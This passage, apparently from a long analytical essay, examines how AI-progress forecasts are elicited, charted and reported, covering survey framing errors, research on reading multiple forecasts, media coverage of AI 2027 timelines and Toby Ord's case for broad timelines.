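Respondents could not answer "none of these". Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum discussion site, argued that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. It included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, while the median forecast by users of the forecasting site Metaculus was that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. Murphy and colleagues had described the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to count that future as slow progress, so the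 28% covers both the scenario as written and any slower progress.

One of the researchers replied that "best matching" was meant to cover slower and faster futures too. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both complaints can be fair, because each scenario combines several kinds of progress, and the slow scenario set a low bar for software but may have set a high one for robots. On METR's estimate of 12-hour tasks, AI roughly met the scenario's software standard in February 2026, almost five years early, but that estimate is little evidence of progress in robotics.

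### Votes reported as probabilities

The original report's main text gave the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the pseudonymous writer titotal showed that the report had confused this with two other quantities. The panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid", and a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario.

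The chance that a scenario happens can differ a lot from the chance that a panel chooses it. In one of titotal's examples, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 20% likely if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

Predicting a share of votes is harder still. Suppose another expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of these shares is 24%, but the median is 10%. The scoring rule determines which one she should give. The institute squares the errors, so 24% would give her the best expected score, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey.

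Some panellists probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The full text took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster (someone with a record of very accurate forecasts) admitted to this mistake. There is no way to tell how many others made it, so correcting the wording of the report can't fully fix the errors in the data.

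By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers still defended the question because anyone will be able to count the votes in 2030 and see which forecasters were right, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what she thinks her peers will conclude. He also pointed out that other evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

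These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the answers can't substitute for probabilities. An expert who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognize this, or she may think the panel's votes will be close to random. titotal suggested asking experts for the probability of each scenario, then asking what the panel is likely to say, which would give researchers both an opinion and a prediction they can score.

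### What the large moderate share means

The data don't show whether the 49% reflects the experts' belief that progress will be moderate or a tendency to default to the middle. Asking for votes can itself produce a large middle share, because some people may choose "moderate" regardless.

The official in the earlier example gives slow progress a 45% chance, medium progress 10% and fast progress 45%. Suppose she expects 30% of a panel to choose the middle scenario if progress turns out slow or fast, and 60% if it turns out medium. She should predict that 33% of the panel will choose it (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60%), although she gives medium progress only a 10% chance.

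Partition dependence would have had the opposite effect on the average. It would have pulled the shares towards an even split of 33% for each of the three scenarios, lowering the moderate share and raising the rapid one. If the panellists didn't adjust far enough from an even split, their considered view might put rapid progress below 23%. The wording may also have favoured the moderate scenario, which the survey introduced as a "middle-of-the-road" future.

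Karger and colleagues provide a partial check by asking for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice. On average, 69 economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The 38 superforecasters gave slow progress slightly more than moderate, at 45.0% and 42.4%. The middle scenario therefore didn't rank first in every group, though it still received nearly half of the economists' probability under a different question. This result is less persuasive because the survey first told people that an earlier panel expected about 48% of votes to go to moderate progress.

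The retraining decision depends on which survey the official uses. With the first panel's figures, Q had a clear advantage over P. With the economists' figures, P is slightly ahead, with an expected loss of 3.3 compared with 3.4 for Q. The official could justify either policy by choosing which experts to cite, though at 14% she would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

The February 2026 wave of the institute's panel gives another reason for caution. The median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were about 24%, 50% and 20% among 231 experts, and 28%, 49% and 20% among 706 members of the public. Yet the two groups had disagreed on much simpler questions. In Murphy and colleagues' report, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Their agreement about the scenarios could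 mean that the layout shaped the answers, or that the public was trying to predict what experts would say.

A cleaner test would randomly give some people a set of scenarios in which the same description is no longer in the middle. The institute said in November 2025 that it was including tests of framing in its surveys and would share more later. Its summaries of the two waves it ran between April and June 2026 don't report results from these tests.

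The first of those waves repeated an older question that avoids some of these problems. The panel gave probabilities for how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which compares AI with past technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the update, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

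The list of levels was the same both times, so its layout probably doesn't explain the rise, though it may have affected both sets of answers. An organization that can't remove a framing effect can still ask the same question each time and track how the answers change.

### Percentages and one-in-X answers

When an event is unlikely, the format of the answer can matter far more than the grouping. The institute reported in 2023 that it had asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median answer was 1 in 15 million when people completed "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning. It was 5%, or 750,000 times as high, when they gave a percentage.

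People who think a risk is tiny may find it awkward to write 0.00001% in a percent box, so they may round up to 1%. The lightning examples could also have lowered the other group's answers. Because the two versions differed in both format and examples, the result doesn't show how much was due to the format alone. It is also weak evidence about scenarios that people consider 20% or 40% likely, where both formats are easy to use.

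It is a serious problem for "extreme progress" scenarios, though. In the earlier retraining example, adding such a scenario made the largest budget the best choice only if the scenario had at least about a 5% chance. If respondents would say 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, the official can't tell from their answers whether the scenario should affect her budget. Before relying on such a number, her advisers should ask for it in both formats, with the same examples, and show her both answers.

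### Probabilities that readers can use

Probabilities are easier to interpret when they refer to ranges of something people can measure. The official's advisers could ask about the longest software tasks that AI will complete 80% of the time, instead of whether progress will be "moderate". In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median forecasts of between 3 and 4 hours for the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result could be compared with the forecasts without a vote on whether progress was rapid.

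The advisers would still need to say where their scenarios fall on the scale, and to leave room at both ends for futures outside the set. They should also say what each range would mean for the decision. That requires *conditional forecasts*, which estimate an outcome assuming a particular scenario happens.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected reported American losses from cybercrime to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A police force can use these figures even if it rejects every estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The survey also put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Probabilities this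 small can vary with the answer format, so the dollar figures are probably safer to rely on.

Conditional forecasts can also use test results as their conditions. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. The survey was meant to show what tests of AI's ability to do AI research would imply. An official planning retraining could similarly ask forecasters how many people would lose their jobs if AI passed a given test by 2028.

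They also show where experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If the official's advisers gave her only the probability of each scenario, they would leave out the larger source of disagreement.

A briefing could put all of this in one table. The figures here are invented.

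| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2030 | Position in the scenario set | Probability | People who need retraining, if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a week | Slower than all | 10% | 20,000 |
| A week to a month | Slow | 20% | 40,000 |
| A month to six months | Medium | 25% | 90,000 |
| Six months to two years | Fast | 25% | 250,000 |
| Over two years | Faster than all | 20% | 600,000 |

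Forecasters who filled in the probabilities directly might drift towards 20% for each row, as they might with any other partition. The advisers can reduce this problem by asking instead for the task lengths at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, then calculating the probabilities from the answers. They can also check that the forecasters would accept the results.

In the medium row, which contains the median, 90,000 people will need retraining. The probability-weighted average across all five rows is 215,000. If the advisers left out the last row because none of their scenarios went that far, and scaled up the other probabilities to total 100%, the average would fall to about 119,000.

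## How readers turn several forecasts into one number

Even if the advisers keep the most extreme row in their table, the official may leave it out when she turns several forecasts into one budget. How she does this can matter as much as the forecasts.

### Five ways to read one chart

Suppose five research teams forecast how many workers will need retraining in 2030, and the official's advisers draw the forecasts as lines on one chart. The lines end at 40,000, 50,000, 60,000, 70,000 and 230,000. Her scheme has room for 100,000 people. Standby contracts with colleges would cost £10 million and let the scheme take everyone. Without them, a shortage of places would do £80 million of harm, so the contracts are worth buying if the chance of a shortage is above one in eight.

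| What she does | What she concludes | Does she buy the contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the lines | 90,000 workers | No |
| Picks the most typical line | 60,000 workers | No |
| Drops the outlier and averages the rest | 55,000 workers | No |
| Plans for the highest line | 230,000 workers | Yes |
| Counts the lines above 100,000 | 20% chance of a shortage | Yes |

Averaging is a sensible way to estimate how many workers will need help. But this decision depends on whether the number passes 100,000, and the average doesn't show that it does in one forecast. Planning for the highest line is right here only because the contracts are cheap. An official who planned that way would also buy them at £70 million, even though a 20% chance of avoiding £80 million of harm is worth only £16 million.

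Counting lines treats the five teams as equally credible. If the team with the highest forecast has a poor record, she can reasonably give its forecast less weight, and the contracts stay worthwhile as long as that weight is at least 57% of what each other forecast gets. Dropping the line gives it no weight, which is much harder to justify. The single lines also don't show how uncertain each team is. The team that predicts 70,000 may think 100,000 is quite possible, which would make a shortage more likely than she would estimate by counting lines.

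### Averaging, picking a winner and dropping the outlier

People differ in how they turn several forecasts into one number. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 500 people each. One used charts with two forecasts and the other used charts with four, in five different styles. Many people tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked the one they thought most likely and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

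Picking a single forecast suits someone who mainly wants to be exactly right. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found signs of this aim across 16 studies. When people had to give one number, they tended to choose the most likely outcome, and they cared less about each extra unit of error as the error grew. So if the official asks each team for one number, each may give her its most likely outcome (the mode), and averaging those won't give her the mean of what the teams believe.

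In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) had people play Red Cross workers deciding whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so they were worth sending if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

In the first experiment, 156 people saw either seven evenly spaced forecasts or a band showing only their outer limits. With either chart, they decided roughly as if they gave the coldest forecast three-quarters of the weight and the mildest a quarter. This is more cautious than averaging the forecasts. Some decision theorists would defend it, since nobody had told the participants how likely each forecast was to be right.

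People were less cautious when the coldest forecast was the outlier. In the second experiment, 142 people saw 20 forecasts, with 19 bunched at one end. When the lone forecast was the coldest, the average weight on the cold end fell to about 36%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that 39% of this group put more than four-fifths of the weight on the mild end, roughly what they would do if they ignored the outlier and averaged the rest. About 31% still leaned towards the cold end. The official's chart has the same shape, with four forecasts close together and the dangerous one far away.

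The participants also required too high a chance of freezing before they sent blankets, typically about 31%, even though many of them described themselves as cautious. This high threshold partly offset their pessimistic reading of the evenly spaced forecasts, so a chart that persuaded them to use a plain average could have led to worse decisions. A better chart can't help much unless readers also know what probability should make them act.

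### The line in the hurricane cone

A chart that highlights one of several possible outcomes can encourage people to settle on it. The US National Hurricane Center's maps show a storm's possible path as a cone that widens with time, often with a line down the middle for the forecast track. In August 2004, the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, Florida. The storm turned early and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda, which was inside the cone. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season*, describe how people focused on the line and paid too little attention to the area around it.

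The cone is also easy to misread. For the 2025 season, the centre still built it from circles around the storm's forecast positions, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's forecast errors over the previous five years. The middle of the storm should therefore be outside the circle about one time in three. The cone also leaves out the storm's size, so a town outside it can still flood. Visitors to the centre's website could hide the line on the map, but that doesn't solve either problem.

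*Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, by Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, reviews later tests of such maps. In one, people expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they mistook uncertainty for strength. In another, people were more willing to evacuate if their home was inside the cone. The edge of the cone, like the centre line, can therefore mislead people, because it looks like the border between danger and safety.

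Replacing the cone with many separate tracks creates another problem. Padilla et al. (2017) found that people understood the overall pattern fairly well, but could give too much weight to a single track when judging one location. A homeowner may worry more than her neighbour because one track crosses her street, though their risks are practically the same.

Hurricane Charley alone can't show how much the centre line contributed to people's surprise. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) tested four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without a mark at the mean. Adding the mark made people's estimates and decisions slightly more biased, in a way that suggests they were discounting the uncertainty.

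Showing only the centre line does more harm. In *Striking a Balance* (2024), people saw real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, without being told which disease it was, and marked the range of deaths they thought possible four weeks later. Those who saw only the mean marked ranges about 43% narrower than those who saw all the forecasts, and their ranges contained the actual outcome much less often. An adviser who can make only one change should therefore add the uncertainty rather than remove the centre line.

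### What people assume inside a range

When a chart or sentence gives a range, readers still have to decide which parts of it are likely. The official who reads "between 40,000 and 230,000 workers" can't tell from it that four of the five forecasts are at or below 70,000. If she assumes the middle of the range is most likely, she will expect about 135,000.

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people interpret numerical ranges. People disagreed a good deal about what a plain range meant. Those who were better with numbers more often imagined something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, and adding a best estimate made this reading more common. Simple graphics reduced the disagreement. In later work, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and political outlook also affected which part of an ambiguous range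 they thought likely, and that this effect weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. So an official who hopes to avoid a large budget may read a plain range as support for a small budget.

A graphic can also mislead readers about how forecasts are distributed. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 440 people climate forecasts as 22 separate lines, nine lines, or one of two shaded bands with a median line. The forecasts formed a bell curve, two clusters, an even spread or the less regular pattern of the original climate models. People who saw a band were more likely to mistake other patterns for a bell curve, and those who saw 22 lines generally identified the true pattern best.

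The test somewhat favoured the lines, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because the answer options for one question were also line drawings. A second question showed the answers as dots for a single year, and the differences were smaller. Bands are still a problem when forecasts form two clusters. If half the teams expect AI progress to stall and half expect it to accelerate, the median line may run through the gap between them, and readers who assume a bell curve centred on that line will think the most likely outcome is one that no team forecast.

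The bands also led people to choose lower upper limits, because a 95% band leaves out the most extreme forecasts. Fading the extreme lines had a similar effect in a second experiment, with 796 people. In one comparison, fading the top line made people 23 percentage points less likely to accept the higher of two upper limits. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most people who chose the lower limit had probably seen the top line but given it less weight. Making extreme lines thinner had no clear effect. An adviser who fades an outlier to tidy up a chart suggests to readers that it is less likely, which misleads them if she doesn't believe that.

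### How many forecasts people want

*Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,299 people on how the number of forecasts in a chart affects readers' trust. In the first, 200 US residents rated their trust in charts of COVID-19 deaths that showed either one to 15 forecasts or a 95% interval around a median. Trust generally rose as the number of forecasts increased from two to nine, then levelled off. From the first two experiments together, the researchers put the plateau at about six to nine forecasts.

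The plateau depended on which forecasts were on the chart. In the second experiment, with 299 people, it came at seven forecasts when the chart included a best case and at five when it included a worst case. There was no clear plateau when the forecasts were close together, perhaps because the lines overlapped and people couldn't tell them apart. Six to nine forecasts is therefore a reasonable starting point for a line chart, but we can't infer from it how many written scenarios an official can absorb.

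People trusted simpler charts more. In the first experiment, the chart with a 95% interval scored about 20 points higher on a 100-point trust scale than the chart with nine forecasts, and the chart with a single median came second. Deaths fell by 32% over the next two weeks, but readers of these two charts were among the least likely to predict a fall, and they were rarely unsure.

This evidence against simple charts is weaker than it looks, because each experiment used forecasts for a single period in which deaths fell. Any chart that made a fall look likely would have scored well. In the second experiment, people who saw an added worst case were less likely to predict the fall, but if deaths had risen, the same chart would have looked the most useful. The results do show that readers with high trust and few doubts can still predict incorrectly.

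Adding an extreme forecast to an interval left more people unsure about the trend. Five of 99 were unsure when they saw the interval alone, compared with 24 of 100 who also saw a best case and 20 of 100 who also saw a worst case. If the official's advisers add a worst-case line to a shaded band, they should explain why the line is outside the band.

A third experiment tested whether the "95%" label explained the trust. The researchers showed 800 people the same interval but labelled it 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%. Average trust was 51 for the 25% label, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. Padilla and colleagues were concerned that people trusted the 25% interval so much, but a 25% interval can be well calibrated, so there is no correct trust rating for it. It is more worrying that readers reacted to the label yet barely distinguished 25% from 50%, which describe very different chances of being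 wrong.

In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 participants to play electricity grid operators deciding whether to shut off a power line before high winds could start a wildfire. Participants first saw one wind forecast and could choose to see up to 19 more. When forecasts were free, they typically looked at five or six, and at more when the right decision was unclear. Whether they saw the highest, the lowest or a typical forecast first made no difference to their decisions.

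But when each forecast cost one cent, many people decided after seeing only the first, even though a second would have shown them the full range and a serious mistake cost 25 cents. Those who saw the lowest forecast first shut off the power less often, including when they should have. Only 19 of the 144 people who saw an extreme or typical forecast first could describe the pattern in the order afterwards.

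Matzen and colleagues point out that such a small cost wouldn't deter real grid operators. But a minister needs time to read each extra forecast. If she reads only the first page of a briefing, she may base her decision on the forecast there, so her advisers shouldn't rely on later pages to correct it.

### Comparing the remedies

A chart can show fewer forecasts without favouring the middle by showing representative ones. *Striking a Balance* sorted 24 to 44 forecasts into eight groups by where they ended, then showed one from each group. An isolated forecast could form its own group, so the method kept the outliers. The researchers compared this chart with seven others in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people.

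In a dot plot, each dot stands for an equally likely outcome, so a reader can count the dots beyond any number she cares about. If ten of 50 dots are above 100,000 workers, the chance of a shortage is 20%. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested such plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paying people according to how well they timed their trips to catch a bus.

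*Hypothetical outcome plots* are animations that convey uncertainty by showing one possible outcome after another. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared them with error bars and with violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| No mark at the mean | Slightly less bias in estimates and decisions | Readers may supply their own centre |
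| Dot plot with 50 dots | Payoffs at 97% of the best possible, about 5 points above a single predicted time | Somebody must first combine the forecasts |
| Animated outcomes | Much better comparisons of two or three quantities, but little gain for one | Takes time to watch and can't be printed |
| Eight representative forecasts | Errors 11–16% smaller than with all forecasts shown, and surprise about 9 points lower out of 100 | No clear gain in trust; outliers look more common than they are |

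These effects come from different tasks and comparisons, so they don't give a ranking. The bus experiment is closest to the official's problem, because passengers also weigh being early against being late. But a bus company can draw its dots from records of many past journeys. The official's advisers would have to decide how much weight to give each team before drawing any dots, and the finished plot would hide the disagreement between teams.

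The result for representative forecasts held up in both experiments, though the gain in accuracy was only just statistically significant in the second. The choice of data may have helped, because the researchers classed only one of their five sets of forecasts as matching what later happened. A method that gives a lone outlier as much space as a large cluster should do well when most forecasters are wrong. The advisers could keep this advantage and reduce the distortion on a chart like the official's by writing beside each line how many forecasts it represents.

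Showing only representative forecasts didn't clearly make the chart easier to use. In the first experiment, people reported less effort and frustration with eight representative forecasts than with all of them, but the researchers had recruited the eight-forecast group later, and it was younger. The difference disappeared when they repeated the comparison within one group. A more elaborate chart that joined clusters of forecasts at each date helped people mark ranges that included the true outcome, mainly because they marked wider ranges. They also trusted this chart less.

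The broader evidence on trust is mixed. Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026), in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, note that some studies find more trust in simple displays with one clear pattern, while others find that showing uncertainty helps people trust a chart to the right degree. Helping the official trust a chart to the right degree is the better aim for an adviser. Even if she likes a chart that makes her feel sure about 60,000, it has failed if the five teams disagree by a factor of almost six.

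A reader can also be given both a summary and the separate forecasts. Yang and colleagues tested this with ten COVID-19 forecasts and a summary based on their medians, asking people to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child to school. People who saw only the ten forecasts responded differently from those who saw only the summary, apparently because of the outliers. Once people had seen both, the order made little difference. This is a reason not to put the summary on the page and the separate forecasts behind a link, since readers who never click will get a different impression from those who do.

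When the advisers know which number matters, they can also print beside the chart, "One of the five teams expects more than 100,000 workers to need retraining." That sentence would have revealed the shortage that three of the five readings in the first table hid. It would be less useful to a colleague in the finance ministry whose own budget covers only 60,000 workers, so the chart still has to show the other forecasts.

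## Reporting when advanced AI may arrive

Most people learn about AI forecasts from a sentence or a headline and never see a chart. A sentence has room for only one or two dates, so its writer has to choose which part of the forecast to keep. A scenario with a year in its title is an unusually well-documented case of that choice going wrong.

### How a forecast became a year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) during 2027. They called this scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures.

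Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, started the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, when his median date for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story kept the 2027 date because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

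*AI 2027* mentioned its authors' uncertainty several times on its website, but the title gave only a year, so people who read nothing else would have missed this. Kokotajlo later thought that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. Others defended using the year because it drew attention to a danger that might be close.

The confusion became public in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered the change.

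In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed three types of mistakes in these articles. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, or with the date the new model produced at median settings. Four of the five publications also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings.

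The group accepted that the second mistake was easy to make because it hadn't prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings. In a comment on a repost of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author said that they had written to every publication. Only one replied, and it denied making an error.

### Three dates from one model

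The mode and the median differ because the distribution is skewed, as in the labour official's forecast. A forecasting model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow. Forecasters can draw the inputs at random thousands of times and take the median of the resulting dates, or they can set each input to its own median and run the model once to get the date at median settings. The two methods can give quite different dates.

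Suppose, for example, that AI has two obstacles left, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years to overcome. The median for each is 2 years, so a run at median settings gives a total of 4 years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take 4 years or less and five take 7 years or more, so the true median is 7 years. The run at median settings gives a shorter time because it leaves out the cases where an obstacle takes 6 years, and one such obstacle is enough to bring the total to at least 7.

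The forecasters also adjust the model's output where they think it is wrong. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for the full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than his model's. His median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought progress after coding was automated would be faster than the model predicted.

The next table compares Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does.

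| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | About 3½ years |

The newspapers correctly reported that he had moved his forecast later. But a reader who saw "2027" become "2030" would have overestimated the change, and wouldn't have known that he still considered 2028 the most likely year.

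### The forecasts since then

The delay was soon out of date. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

In the later November forecast, the whole group expected AI that could replace a company's best researchers to arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

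The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even the most aggressive version of their model, so a forecast can be too narrow even when the full distribution is published.

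Their update contains several dates that a reporter could mistake for "the new forecast". Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when the authors kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The 35–65% figure is also easy to misread, since it is the spread of the forecasters' probabilities for a single deadline, not a range of dates.

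The press also often reports the earliest date in a forecast. For example, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the news site Defense One, includes the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A forecaster could use that wording whether they thought the chance was 3% or 60%, so the claim is hard to prove wrong, and readers can't tell from it whether to expect the event.

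In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the November update, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He also listed several events that people mean by "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, humans losing the ability to change course, and everyone being dead, so two people who give different years may be talking about different events.

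Reporters can show more accurately how forecasts are changing by following the same people over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a group's average forecast can move because its membership changed, even if nobody changed their mind. It also found that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### The argument for broad timelines

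In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that covers a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones. He was considering AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and could double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

His argument starts from the fact that well-informed people disagree widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The second premise is that the evidence is too weak to settle who is right. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must therefore believe they judge the evidence better than equally capable people do, and when two equally capable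 people disagree, that belief is wrong half the time.

Ord's third premise is that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the distribution he had published by then peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

He then divided Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. There was a 28% chance that the AI would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

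In Ord's account, a minister who hears that the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain may make two mistakes. She may feel free to believe whichever credible date suits her. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. She may also wait for the experts to agree, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much.

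The second premise is the weakest. People who give different dates are often forecasting different events, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Some forecasters also have better evidence or records than others. But the conclusion still holds as long as nobody has a record good enough to justify ignoring all the others. The AI Futures Project's surprise in November suggests that even specialists who update their forecasts every few months should leave room for error.

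A broad distribution can still put a lot of probability on early dates. Someone who gives 50% to the next thirteen months and spreads the rest over several decades has broad timelines but still faces an urgent problem. When to be ready also depends on how harmful it would be to be early or late, as in the planning-date rule, so the width of the distribution alone doesn't determine it.

### Whether to aim at early arrival anyway

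Critics of Ord's advice accept the broad distribution of arrival dates but think most people working on AI risk should still prepare for early arrival, because their work would do more good in that case. They argue that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. They also consider early arrival more dangerous, which leaves more harm to prevent. And they think work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, while preparing for late arrival helps less often if AI comes early. One of these critics gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

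Ord agreed that work is worth more while few people are doing it. But he thought that people who had already made AI their career were underrating projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organization or a field of research. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gave a 20% chance that advanced AI would arrive first, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

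A little algebra shows what they disagree about. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late and *k* units if it arrives early. A slow project does *V* units of good if AI arrives late, and none if it arrives early. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the slow project is better when

*V* > 1 + *kp* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off | How many times better the slow project must be if *k* = 1 | The same if *k* = 3 |
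|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 10 |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. At his 20% chance of early arrival, many slow projects would pass this test even if early work did three times as much good, but at 75% hardly any would. So the dispute is mostly about the chance of early arrival and how much more good a quick project does in that case. Forecasts made since March have raised estimates of that chance.

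In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests that the median date for superintelligence may now be early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He advises most people without technical skills to work on things that could have an effect within 6 to 12 months, such as persuading AI companies to slow down or pause, or lobbying for a law or executive order in California. Mowshowitz is equally worried about plans that assume more time, but he also calls a plan bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

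This dispute is about how people who already work on AI risk should divide their efforts, and the labour official faces a different decision. Ord thinks governments generally do too little to prepare for early arrival, and his critics would probably agree, so both sides would support her standby contracts.

### How the question changes the answer

The date also depends on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*.

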